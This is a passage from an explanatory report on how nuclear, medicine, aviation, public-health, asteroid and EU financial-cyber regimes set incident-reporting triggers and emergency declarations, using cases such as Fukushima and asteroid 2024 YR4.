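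The wording of the two rules differs slightly. A lost safety function requires a phone call only if the problem still existed "at the time of discovery". Suppose the crew had reopened the valves themselves, and a supervisor noticed the mistake in the records a week later. The plant would not have to call under this provision, because the regulator would have nothing urgent to do. It would still have to send a written report within 60 days, because other plants could make the same mistake. Both rules cover events up to three years before the date of discovery.

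Plants must submit the written report "regardless of the significance" of the part that started the event. The report must explain what happened clearly enough for a knowledgeable reader who has never seen the plant. It must also give the cause of each failure and personnel error, if known, the corrective action planned, and which other equipment could have done the failed system's job. An INES rater would need much of the same information.

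Some events require a written report but not necessarily a call. One example is when a single cause disables two independent parts of the same safety system. The voltage surge at Forsmark would have qualified because it kept two of the four emergency generators from connecting. A planned news release requires a call but does not by itself require a written report.

### A harmless event that plants must report

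The NRC's public event notifications include many about doors. At a boiling-water reactor, the building around the inner containment serves as a second containment. Fans keep the air pressure inside slightly lower than outside, so air leaks in rather than out, and filters can catch radioactive material before the air leaves. Staff enter through an airlock and must keep at least one of its two doors closed.

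Sometimes both airlock doors are open at once, often for only a few seconds, because an interlock fails or two people open them at the same moment. Closing either door fixes the problem. If the reactor is running normally and there is no radioactive material in the building's air, nobody is harmed, and the event would probably be rated Level 0 on INES.

Having both doors to a reactor building open at once, even very briefly, can meet the legal test for losing a safety function, because the operator cannot rely on the building to control a release while they are open. The exemption for a failed component with a working backup does not apply, because there is no second reactor building. The plant must therefore call the regulator within eight hours and submit a written report within 60 days.

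One such call is of little use. Several from the same plant may show that the interlock is badly designed, and several from different plants may show that the plants bought the same faulty part. Nobody could find either pattern if each shift supervisor discarded the reports that seemed trivial.

The NRC can fine an operator that fails to report an event. Operators do not have to grade an event before calling, but the NRC in effect grades it if they fail to call, because its enforcement policy ties the seriousness of the violation to the significance of the unreported event. The agency does not normally cite an operator that was unaware of the event. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants* contains a similar duty to notify for new types of reactors.

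### Warning other countries

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms had gone off that day at Forsmark in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away. In September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a country to tell others about an accident that may affect them.

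The treaty applies when an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect safety in another country. A government can therefore have a duty to report before any material escapes or anyone is hurt. It must "forthwith" notify the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, of what happened, when and where. It must then promptly supply information that helps them limit the consequences, such as the likely make-up of the release and the weather forecast.

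The treaty's test includes no quantity of radiation or INES level. INES did not exist when the treaty was adopted in 1986, but a level would have been a poor trigger anyway. A release from a plant in the middle of a large country might be harmless to neighbouring countries, while the same release from a plant on a border might matter a great deal to them. The Forsmark event of 2006 was rated Level 2 although a release never became likely, so it would not have met the test.

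The treaty leaves the decision to the government with the most to lose from admitting an accident, and it sets no deadline in hours and no penalty. Countries can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but they can also opt out of both. Radiation monitors abroad may give governments a stronger reason to comply, since neighbouring countries are likely to detect a large release even if it goes unreported.

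### Serious and severe reactions to medicines

Medicines regulators distinguish "severe" reactions from "serious" ones, though most people use the words interchangeably. The 1994 guideline E2A from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, uses "severe" for the intensity of a reaction and "serious" for its outcome. Whether a company must report a reaction quickly depends on its seriousness, not its severity.

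Drug trials distinguish between how severe a reaction is and whether it is serious. Suppose one person in a trial of a new arthritis drug develops a severe headache but recovers by the evening after taking a painkiller. Another develops a mild rash, and a doctor who has not seen this reaction before admits the patient to hospital overnight as a precaution. Only the rash counts as serious, because it led to a hospital admission.

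A reaction is serious if it results in death, is life-threatening, requires admission to hospital or a longer stay there, causes a lasting or significant disability, or causes a birth defect. Doctors can also count other medically important events as serious, such as a convulsion that they treat without admitting the patient. "Life-threatening" means that the patient was at risk of death at the time, so the term doesn't cover a reaction that might have killed the patient only if it had been worse. By contrast, raters using the INES near-miss method start from the worst outcome that was possible.

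Hospital admission is a convenient test because it is dated and appears in the patient's records. Two companies applying it to the same case will usually agree. But admission also depends partly on how cautious the doctor was and whether a bed was free. A regulator can tolerate this error in a reporting trigger, since a cautious admission just leads to an extra report. The EU AI Act also defines a "serious incident" by its outcomes.

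A serious reaction needs a rapid report only if there is a reasonable suspicion that the drug caused it and it is unexpected, meaning that the information already available about the drug does not describe it. A reaction also counts as unexpected if it is more severe than the one described. For example, rapid liver failure is unexpected if the trial documents list only inflammation of the liver.

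A company running a drug trial has seven days to notify regulators of an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, and eight more days to complete the report. It has 15 days to report other serious, unexpected reactions, such as a serious rash that is new to the researchers and that they suspect the drug caused. A mild headache goes into the trial's ordinary records.

The reporting period begins as soon as the company knows of an identifiable patient, a suspect drug, an identifiable source for the information and a reaction that appears to qualify. The deadline applies even if the company has not established that the drug caused the reaction. The guideline is not a law, but the United States and the EU have written the same deadlines into their rules for clinical trials.

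### Reporting first and rating later in aviation

EU Regulation 376/2014 places the first duty on individuals. Pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers, ground handlers and certain others must report any occurrence on an official list within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. They normally report to their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the aviation authority. The list for aircraft operations includes a landing on the wrong runway, a crew member who becomes incapacitated, and a collision-avoidance alert instructing the pilot to climb or descend.

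Suppose an air traffic controller clears two airliners to the same altitude on crossing paths. Each plane's collision-avoidance system sounds an alert, the pilots follow its instructions, and the planes pass safely. The pilots must report the incident because the alert is on the list of reportable events, so they do not have to estimate how close they came to a collision.

The risk rating comes afterwards. Airlines and other organisations assess the risk of the occurrences they report, using whatever method they choose. The authority reviews that assessment and applies the European Risk Classification Scheme, in use since January 2023. An assessor first identifies the worst accident the occurrence could credibly have caused, such as a collision between two airliners, and assigns a letter for its severity. The assessor then checks eight types of barrier, including procedures, the crew's awareness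 of the situation and warning systems, to determine which failed and which could still have prevented the accident. This produces a digit, which is combined with the letter to give the risk score.

The method resembles the INES table for near misses, and it can give a high score to an event that caused no harm. But the score cannot be a reason to delay or omit the report, because the authority calculates it from the report.

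If an organisation finds a safety risk in the occurrence, it must send the authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days and should normally finish the analysis within three months. As under the American nuclear rules, organisations report the first facts separately from the explanation.

It also protects the people who report. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of their reports, and governments must generally not take action over unintentional breaches that they know about only because someone reported them. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or an obvious and serious disregard of risk, and national criminal law can still apply. Authorities must leave personal details out of their occurrence databases. American nuclear plants have less need for anonymity because the legal duty to report rests on the company. The written report must still explain the human errors behind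 an event.

### Why most triggers are low and based on the type of event

The person who must decide whether to report an incident usually knows what happened before they know how serious it was. A pilot knows that an alert sounded, and a technician can see that a valve is shut. If the duty to report depended on a severity level, the reporting period could not start until a specialist had worked out how close the event came to an accident.

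Type-based triggers are also easier to enforce. Inspectors can compare a plant's control room log with the calls it made and look for missing reports. They would find it much harder to prove that a supervisor should have judged an event more severe. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements*, an index of the agency's rules, accordingly has separate entries for events such as the theft or loss of radioactive material, excessive exposures, and radiation doses to an embryo or nursing child.

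A list can cover only events that someone thought of in advance, so reporting rules usually add a broader provision. The American nuclear rules include any "unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety". The medicines guideline includes other medically important events, and the EU aviation regulation provides for voluntary reports of anything not on the list. These provisions catch new problems, but they require the judgement that the list was supposed to avoid. Two engineers can easily disagree about whether a condition "significantly" degrades safety, and both have an incentive to decide that it doesn't, because that means less paperwork.

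### Too many reports

Low reporting thresholds produce many reports of little use. The cancer drug office at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received an average of about 17,700 rapid reports a year from clinical trials between 2006 and 2014. Jarow and colleagues (2016), in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, examined 160 of the office's reports, chosen at random, and judged only 22 of them (14 percent) informative.

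Companies send the FDA many reports that are not useful, despite the tests for seriousness, unexpectedness and suspected cause. This is probably because a company risks a penalty if it fails to report a reaction that the drug caused, but risks almost nothing if it reports one that the disease caused. In cancer trials, where many patients are already very ill, the disease regularly causes deaths and hospital admissions. The FDA's reviewers then have to find the few useful reports among the rest. One remedy is to analyse the cases together and compare patients who took the drug with those who did not, since it is hard to tell what caused a single heart attack in an elderly patient.

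The NRC has tried several times to reduce the reporting burden on nuclear plants. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) introduced an eight-hour deadline for some events that plants previously had to report within four hours or less, and extended the deadline for written reports from 30 days to 60. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* describes an industry petition, which the agency accepted for review in 2018, to abolish the one-, four- and eight-hour calls except those about declared emergencies.

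Industry commenters told the NRC (2021) that losing the calls would not harm their organisations. Several said they learned about problems at other plants mainly from the written reports, NRC inspection reports and other notices, and an industry database. This is good evidence that the calls do little for learning, though it comes from companies that would save money without them. The comments do not address the calls' other purpose, letting the regulator respond on the same day.

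The NRC has since worked on a narrower change, and its *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* weighs the costs and benefits. The subject is now part of a wider overhaul of reactor regulation. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists an update to nonemergency event reporting among the changes the NRC proposed in September. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final rule, so the details of the calls may change soon.

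### Too few reports

Medicine also has the best-known measurements of under-reporting. Once a drug is on sale, regulators depend heavily on doctors and other health workers to notice and report adverse reactions. In many countries this reporting is voluntary. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared the number of reports with an independent estimate of how many reactions occurred. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions went unreported.

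Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often. In the 19 studies that looked at specific serious or severe reactions to particular drugs, the median share that went unreported was 85 percent. The estimates depend on how each study counted unreported reactions, and the studies are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap between the reactions that occurred and those that were reported.

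Drug companies tend to over-report reactions in clinical trials, while doctors tend to under-report them in ordinary practice. The wording of the reporting test explains little of this difference. A drug company has a department for reporting and faces a legal penalty if it fails to report. A busy doctor has to fill in a form, is not certain that the drug caused the reaction, and often faces no penalty for not reporting.

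The wording of reporting rules does matter in hospitals. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (inspector general of the US health department, 2012) examined cases in which medical reviewers had found from patients' records that care had harmed the patient. The hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only about 14 percent of these cases. In roughly six in ten of all the cases, administrators said that staff had not considered the event reportable. In another quarter, staff normally reported that type of event but had not this time.

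A higher fine or a shorter deadline will not make staff report an event they do not recognise as reportable. A list of specific events would probably help more, if it is short enough to remember. When staff recognise the event but do not report it, fear of blame is a more likely explanation and needs a different remedy.

Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment and press coverage. A new law then made the reports confidential and protected controllers from penalties if they reported promptly. Naviair, the national air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The law also made it an offence not to report, and the new system accepted a wider range of events, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the increase came from the protection alone.

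## How emergencies are declared without a severity rating

Most reporting deadlines run to hours or days, because the event is usually over by the time anyone reports it. In an emergency, the event is still going on, and the staff on duty have only minutes and incomplete readings to work with. Staff at American nuclear plants compare what they can see with a list drawn up in advance, rather than trying to work out how severe the event is. The list gives both the declaration to make and the actions to start.

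### Four classes of nuclear emergency

The plants use four emergency classes, which NRC's *Emergency Classification* defines roughly as follows:

| Class | State of the plant | What the declaration sets off |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety may have degraded, or there is a security threat. Any release needing action off the site would take further failures | Staff get ready and begin the first steps of the emergency plan |
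| Alert | Safety has degraded substantially, or could. Any release should be far below the federal guides for protecting the public | Emergency staff stand by, and outside authorities receive current information |
| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed, or probably will. Any release should stay below the guides beyond the site boundary | Emergency centres open, monitoring teams go out, and the people who would run an evacuation take up their posts |
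| General Emergency | The core is badly damaged or soon will be, or attackers have taken physical control from the staff. Doses beyond the site could exceed the guides | Planned measures to protect the public begin |

The Environmental Protection Agency's federal guides advise authorities to consider moving people who would otherwise receive between 10 and 50 mSv over four days.

Declaring any of the three lower classes mainly gets staff ready for the next one. In a Site Area Emergency, the evacuation staff are at their posts before anyone has told residents to leave. If the plant recovers, the staff go home after a few hours' work. A supervisor can therefore declare a lower class early without doing much harm. The classes also cover attacks on a plant, which INES excludes.

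### The readings behind a declaration

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, publishes a standard method for deciding which class applies. It starts from a general "initiating condition", such as a loss of electrical power. Each plant turns this condition into *emergency action levels*, the specific readings or observations that require a declaration. A version on file with the NRC calls for levels that are "clearly defined and readily observable".

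Electrical power is a good example, because most of a plant's pumps and instruments depend on it. Plants normally take power from the grid and keep diesel generators as a backup. Under the standard action levels, 15 minutes without the grid is an Unusual Event. If the plant spends 15 minutes one failure away from losing all AC power, it is an Alert. Fifteen minutes with no AC power is a Site Area Emergency. This becomes a General Emergency if staff are unlikely to restore power within the time the plant can cope without it, often four hours, or if readings show that core cooling is failing.

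Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid at 2:00 a.m. and its two diesel generators start. The supervisor declares an Unusual Event at 2:15. One generator fails at 2:40, so the supervisor declares an Alert at 2:55. The other fails at 3:10, and the supervisor declares a Site Area Emergency at 3:25. At 3:40 the mechanics report that a part they need will not arrive until the evening, and the grid company does not expect to restore power any sooner. The supervisor immediately declares a General Emergency, although the fuel is intact and no radioactive material has escaped. At that moment the event could not rate above Level 3 on INES.

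According to NRC training material, plant staff have 15 minutes from the first indications to classify the event and declare the emergency, and another 15 to notify the state and county. They can take longer to call the NRC, because the NRC does not run the evacuation.

Staff do not get more time by debating what the readings mean. At the Cooper plant in Nebraska, the 15 minutes start when operators have indications that the plant has exceeded an action level, according to a document held by the NRC. Criteria for escalating AI incidents would need similar indicators that people on duty can check before they understand the cause.

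Other action levels depend on the three barriers between the fuel and the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building. The event is an Alert if the cladding or the cooling circuit is lost or may soon be lost. It is a Site Area Emergency if any two barriers are lost or may soon be lost. The supervisor declares a General Emergency, the highest class, when two barriers are lost and the third is lost or may soon be lost, so the declaration can come while the containment is still holding.

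Fixed action levels produce some unnecessary declarations. In 2020, two of the seven Unusual Events at American power reactors occurred at sites with older action levels and would probably not have required a declaration under the newer ones. This error rate is tolerable because the main effect of declaring an Unusual Event is to make staff pay attention. The NRC has since added a 2024 edition of the method to the documents that plants may follow.

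### Who has to leave

In a General Emergency, the plant recommends protective measures, and state or local officials decide which residents should evacuate. A typical first recommendation is to evacuate everyone within two miles and people up to five miles downwind. Officials then have to consider the roads, the weather, the number of people and whether moving them would be more dangerous than telling them to stay indoors, as it might be in a snowstorm.

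An INES rating doesn't account for wind direction or how many people live nearby. Two plants with equally large releases get the same level even if one is upwind of a city and the other is on an empty coast with the wind blowing out to sea. That is sensible for a measure of what happened at the plant, but officials in the two places would need to give very different orders.

The first evacuation has to depend on the condition of the plant rather than on a forecast of the release. Control room staff cannot predict when most severe releases will start, how large they will be or how high the plume will rise, and a release may last for days while the wind changes. The IAEA encourages countries to use computer models to estimate releases for INES ratings, but warns against relying on the same models for urgent protective measures.

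### Fukushima, March and April 2011

The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March, and the tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant about 50 minutes later. At about 16:45 the operator, TEPCO, reported that it could not confirm that water was reaching two of the reactors. Japanese law left the formal declaration of a nuclear emergency to the prime minister, who made it at 19:03. Under the American action levels, the staff of a plant that had lost all AC power would have declared a Site Area Emergency within about half an hour, and a General Emergency once they saw that power would not return in time.

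The table sets the main orders to residents beside the provisional ratings from the regulator, NISA.

| Date in 2011 | Orders and advice to residents | INES rating announced |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 20:50 | The prefecture orders evacuation within 2 km | |
| 11 March, 21:23 | The national government extends this to 3 km and tells people out to 10 km to stay indoors | |
| 12 March, 05:44 | Evacuation within 10 km | |
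| 12 March, 18:25 | Evacuation within 20 km | Level 4 that night, for Unit 1 |
| 15 March | People between 20 and 30 km to stay indoors | |
| 18 March | | Level 5 for each of Units 1, 2 and 3 |
| 25 March | The government encourages people between 20 and 30 km to leave | |
| 11 April | The government announces plans to evacuate areas beyond 20 km, mainly to the north-west | |
| 12 April | | Level 7 for the plant as a whole |
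| 22 April | The new evacuation areas take effect, and the government closes the 20 km zone | |

By the time NISA announced Level 4, the authorities had ordered four evacuations around the plant. They gave the 3 km order because the reactors might be without cooling, and the 10 km order because pressure was building up in Unit 1's containment. The 20 km order followed a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1. If they had waited for Level 5 (officially an accident with "wider consequences"), people close to the plant would have stayed at home for a week.

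The two later rises in the rating did not cause evacuations either. The government decided to move people out of the areas to the north-west because they might otherwise receive 20 mSv over a year. These areas included the village of Iitate, where rain and snow had brought down radioactive material in mid-March. The decision required measurements of the ground where people lived, which could not be replaced by the total release from the plant, the figure that determined Level 7.

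The evacuation orders had serious flaws. Japan had intended to use computer forecasts of the plume to decide whom to move, but the forecasters lacked data on the release, so the government set circular zones around the plant and widened them three times. Some families had to move repeatedly. More than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after the evacuation, from causes such as interrupted care, not radiation. How well a quick declaration protects people depends on the plans it triggers, and these plans did not provide properly for people who could not walk to a bus. Japan's new regulator changed the approach in 2012, so that plant conditions now trigger an evacuation within about 5 km before any release.

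### What the ratings added to the confusion

While Japan rated the accident at Level 4, foreign experts publicly disagreed, and by 15 March the head of the French nuclear regulator was putting it at Level 6. A day later, the United States advised its citizens to move 80 km away from the plant, four times the distance of the Japanese evacuation. This advice did not depend on an INES level, but anyone following the news could easily have concluded that the Japanese authorities were playing the accident down.

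The rating rose to Level 7 a day after the announcement about Iitate and the other new areas, and the timing probably encouraged the mistaken belief that the accident was getting worse.

In an annex to its 2014 guidelines, the IAEA draws lessons from this for accidents that are still developing. It wants countries to agree in advance who approves a rating during an accident, and to practise the process in emergency exercises. It advises officials not to guess a level to satisfy the press once an accident begins. If they have announced "a major event" and activated the emergency plan, they should not also publish a low rating.

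Where cooling has failed widely, the IAEA considers Level 5 more likely to be right than Level 4, because most of the fuel will probably melt. By this standard, NISA's Level 4 rating on the night of 12 March was too low, because Unit 1 had been without adequate cooling for more than a day.

The IAEA wants officials who change a provisional rating to say whether the accident has changed, new information has arrived, or someone has refined the assessment. Such a statement on 12 April would have addressed the main misunderstanding. If nothing has changed, the IAEA still recommends saying so regularly, because other people may offer their own ratings if officials are silent. It also gives foreign regulators a stock reply for declining to rate another country's accident.

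The IAEA's suggested wording for the first days, "at least Level 3", can sound reassuring when the event could be as high as Level 7, and newspapers may well drop "at least". In the first hours, it would probably be better to give no number, which the IAEA also allows, and to say when one will be available.

### Outbreaks: one party notifies and another declares

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, also separate reporting an event from declaring an emergency. A government notifies the World Health Organization (WHO) of a possible emergency, and WHO's Director-General then decides whether it is one.

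For a few diseases, the government has no judgement to make. A single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype always requires notification. For other events, officials use a decision tool in Annex 2 of the regulations, which has four questions:

- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
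- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A government must notify WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. Suppose five people in a port town develop severe pneumonia and laboratories cannot identify the cause. The event is serious and unexpected, so the government must report it despite the small number of cases. A contaminated batch of exported baby formula can also qualify, because it is serious and could lead to trade restrictions, even though the illness does not spread from person to person. A large seasonal outbreak of cholera in a remote district where the disease is common might get only one yes. Officials must still go through the questions every time, because cholera is on a second list of diseases, including plague, yellow fever and Ebola, for which this is required.

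The test requires judgement rather than a number of deaths or a grade, so two officials can disagree about whether an outbreak is "unusual". Requiring any two "yes" answers out of four reduces this problem, since a government that is unsure of one answer may still have to notify because of the others.

The deadline has a weakness that the American nuclear rules avoid. Under Article 6, as reproduced by the Council of the European Union, a country must notify WHO within 24 hours *of its assessment*, so a slow assessment delays the report. The regulations partly deal with this by expecting countries to be able to assess urgent events within 48 hours. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, including the press, and ask the government to verify them.

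A notified event becomes a *public health emergency of international concern* only if WHO's Director-General finds that it is extraordinary, puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease, and may need a coordinated international response. A committee of experts advises the Director-General, who makes the decision. For MERS, a respiratory disease first identified in 2012, the committee met ten times and WHO never declared an emergency. In July 2022, the Director-General declared an emergency over mpox, although nine members of the committee were against a declaration and six were in favour.

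This second decision can be very slow. The Democratic Republic of the Congo announced an Ebola outbreak in August 2018, and WHO declared an emergency in July 2019, after the committee had advised against it three times. Health workers did not need a declaration to act, so treatment and vaccination started in the meantime. A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, for example on travel, but they do not bind governments. A WHO declaration is therefore much less closely tied to action than a General Emergency at a nuclear plant.

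Until recently, the International Health Regulations provided for only one kind of emergency declaration. WHO made that declaration for Covid-19 on 30 January 2020 and then had no higher formal alarm to raise. On 11 March the Director-General described the outbreak as a pandemic. The word had no legal effect under the regulations, but much of the world took it as the real alarm.

Amendments adopted in 2024 create a higher tier called a *pandemic emergency*. The event must already meet the test for an international emergency and be caused by an infectious disease. The disease must be spreading widely in several countries, exceeding what their health systems can handle, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. A high risk of each is enough, so the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before health systems are overwhelmed. The event must also require rapid and fair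 international action involving whole governments and societies.

Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB* reports that Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who had co-led an international review of the Covid-19 response, called it "excellent" that the regulations now define the term. The definition should prevent another argument about what "pandemic" means. The amendments add a tier above the existing one but none below it, so they don't help with outbreaks that deserve some attention but fall short of an international emergency. The new tier has applied in most countries since September 2025, and a WHO circular (2024) gives 19 September 2026 as the date for countries with a longer transition. The United States rejected the amendments, as governments were allowed to do.

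### Asteroids: a public scale and separate thresholds

Astronomers can calculate years in advance the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, and they use the Torino Scale to explain the danger to the public. The scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of a collision with the damage it would cause. According to NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, Level 1 is a routine discovery that gives the public no reason for concern, and Levels 8 to 10 are certain collisions. The level does not depend on how much time is left before the encounter, although some levels are described as meriting more attention if the encounter is near.

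Agencies need to know how much time is left before an asteroid impact, because building a spacecraft takes far longer than evacuating a coast. They therefore have separate thresholds, which IAWN and SMPAG proposed in *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)* (2017). IAWN is an international network of observatories that issues warnings, and SMPAG is an international group that brings space agencies together to plan missions.

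- **Warn governments:** The chance of impact exceeds 1 percent and the asteroid is more than 10 metres across.
- **Prepare on the ground:** The chance exceeds 10 percent, the asteroid is more than 20 metres across and the impact would come within 20 years.
- **Plan a space mission:** The chance exceeds 1 percent, the asteroid is more than 50 metres across and the impact would come within 50 years.

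Mission planning starts at a lower probability than preparation on the ground because it needs more time. The groups chose 1 percent for warnings as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late.

The warning threshold also includes asteroids that would rate very low on the public Torino Scale. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 was about 20 metres across, damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people. A 15-metre asteroid would probably be at Level 0 even if it were certain to hit, because Level 0 covers bodies that burn up in the atmosphere, but IAWN would still have to warn governments about it.

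### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The thresholds had their first real use in January 2025. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reconstructs what happened from interviews and some 900 emails. The asteroid, then thought to be 40 to 90 metres across, had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032.

| Date | Chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
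| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | A telescope in Chile discovers the asteroid |
| 31 December | Still far below 1% | CNEOS tells NASA's planetary defence office that it is at Torino Level 1 |
| 27 January 2025 | Just over 1% | Three orbit centres agree on the figure, which means Level 3 |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN warns the United Nations and the mission planners |
| 31 January | 1.3% | The mission planners decide that it is too early to act |
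| 5 February | 1.6% | They reach the same conclusion at a second meeting |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The probability peaks |
| 20 or 21 February | Below 1% | New observations move the likely path away from the Earth |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN withdraws the warning |

The estimated chance of impact rose to 3.1 percent because better observations had narrowed the asteroid's possible positions and the Earth was still among them, not because the asteroid was changing course. If the possible positions on the day form a line 100 Earth diameters long, with the Earth somewhere on it, and each is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1 percent. If better observations cut the line to a third of its length and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 percent. If a further cut leaves the Earth off the line, the chance falls almost to zero. On 22 January Paul Chodas, the director of CNEOS,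 told colleagues that the figure might reach 4 or 5 percent "before (hopefully) dropping to zero".

IAWN's warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), said that the probability of impact could rise to "a couple tens of percent" by the spring but would more likely fall back below 1 percent. It also gave the chance of a miss, almost 99 percent, and the date when observations would have to stop. For a nuclear accident, the IAEA similarly recommends saying what is still unknown and when an answer may come.

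Applying even a numerical threshold took some judgement. Around 21 January, CNEOS put the chance of impact at about 0.5 percent and the European Space Agency's centre at 0.99 percent. The *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that IAWN began to coordinate its notification once all three centres agreed that the asteroid had crossed the threshold. The warning went out two days later. That delay would be disastrous at a nuclear plant, but it made no difference here because the possible impact was almost eight years away.

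The mission planners had more discretion than a nuclear shift supervisor. The impact probability was high enough to require planning, and the asteroid was probably large enough. On its website, SMPAG acknowledges the threshold and explains why it chose to wait. Telescopes could follow the asteroid until April or May, and waiting until then would use little of the time available for a mission. Borzych describes the thresholds as guidance and "not prescriptive directives". Waiting turned out to be right, and it was reasonable at the time because the planners had set a date for the next decision.

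The odds of impact never came close to the 10 percent threshold for preparing on the ground. NASA also held off on detailed damage assessments for particular places. It asked outside organisations not to publish maps of the possible impact zone, on the grounds that the estimates had large errors. However, the IAWN warning did list the broad regions at risk, from the eastern Pacific to South Asia.

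IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the remaining chance of an impact with Earth at 1 in 26,000 and ruled out any significant risk for the next century. IAWN's *2024 YR4*, a later summary of the case, gives the asteroid's diameter as about 60 metres and reports that observations in February 2026 also ruled out a collision with the Moon.

The one clear failure happened before the asteroid reached any official threshold. Radar could have measured its orbit very precisely, but the only suitable radar could observe it only until about 29 December, just before it settled at Level 1. Astronomers at a NASA infrared telescope could have observed it until 2 January, but they had not heard about it. Level 1 correctly indicated that the public had no need to worry, but the discovery was urgent for specialists whose instruments work only while an asteroid is close, and nobody had given them a separate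 alert. NASA tried out an automatic alert of this kind for another asteroid in April 2025.

### Would one number be clearer?

Separate systems are harder to teach than a single scale. Someone who hears that a plant has declared a Site Area Emergency, that the event is provisionally at Level 3 and that the evacuation covers 10 km may reasonably ask which of these indicates how bad it is. Most people will never read the definitions, and they are used to getting one number for an earthquake.

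The confusion over Fukushima is some evidence for this view, but a combined scale would have made the problem worse. If the evacuation orders had depended on the INES level, NISA would have had to either publish Level 5 or higher on 11 March, without evidence of melted fuel or a large release, or leave people near the reactors. Each later correction to the rating would also have seemed to require changing the orders. On 12 April, the government might have had to explain why a jump of two levels did not call for a much larger evacuation.

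A single number can also mislead people when there is no rival system. The original Torino Scale described Levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". The Los Angeles Times' *Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming* reports that Richard Binzel, the astronomer who created the scale, found that this wording alarmed people more than astronomers had expected. In 2005 astronomers changed it to "meriting attention by astronomers", which made clearer who needed to respond. Rayl (2005) quotes Binzel as saying that the calculations behind the levels were "still exactly the same".

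The Torino Scale, which rates asteroid impact hazards, is the best case for combining severity ratings with emergency declarations. It uses a forecast, and a 1 percent chance of impact both separates Level 3 from lower levels and triggers a warning to governments. This works when experts can calculate the probability, publish it and revise it over weeks. Nobody can calculate the size of a future radioactive release this way during the first night of a nuclear accident. Even for asteroids, the agencies also needed thresholds for size and time.

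Officials can reduce the confusion without merging the two systems. The American emergency classes have names instead of numbers, so nobody can mistake one for an INES level. Names like "Site Area Emergency" are still obscure, so the announcement has to begin by telling people whether to leave now, stay indoors, or do nothing for the moment. People in Iitate in April 2011 needed to know that the government wanted them to move within about a month because of the dose they would receive by staying, which they could not have worked out from an INES rating of 5 or 7.

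## Cyber and financial rules that tie duties to a severity grade

When a bank in the European Union has a computer failure, it must grade the failure to determine whether it has to report it. If the grade is "major", the bank must notify its supervisor within hours, inform its board, and tell any customers whose money is at stake. EU financial law requires none of this for lower grades. China has a similar system for anyone who runs a computer network. The United States grades cyber incidents mainly to decide how federal agencies respond. In Britain, an independent body publishes a grade after the incident, but the grade doesn't require anyone to act.

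### The EU's test for a major incident

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to 20 types of financial firm, including banks, insurers and stock exchanges, since 17 January 2025. It defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and also harms its data or services, so most near misses do not count. Firms may choose whether to report serious cyber threats that have not yet caused harm.

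The test is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). The incident must first have affected critical services. These include the systems behind a firm's important functions and any service that needs a regulator's authorisation, and a successful break-in by an attacker also counts. The incident must then meet at least two of six thresholds:

| Criterion | What meets the threshold (any one is enough) |
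|---|---|
| Customers and transactions | More than 10% of the service's customers, or more than 100,000 of them; more than 30% of the financial firms it deals with; more than 10% of a normal day's transactions by number or value; or any client who matters especially to the business or the market |
| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different customers; a likely breach of regulatory requirements; or a likely loss of customers that would hurt the business |
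| Duration | More than 24 hours in all, or more than 2 hours' downtime for a critical service |
| Geography | Effects in two or more EU countries |
| Data | Damage to data, or loss of access or secrecy, that harms the firm's business aims or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | Likely to exceed €100,000 |

The percentages keep the test meaningful for small firms. The 100,000-customer threshold is mainly for large firms, where even a bad failure might affect less than a tenth of their customers.

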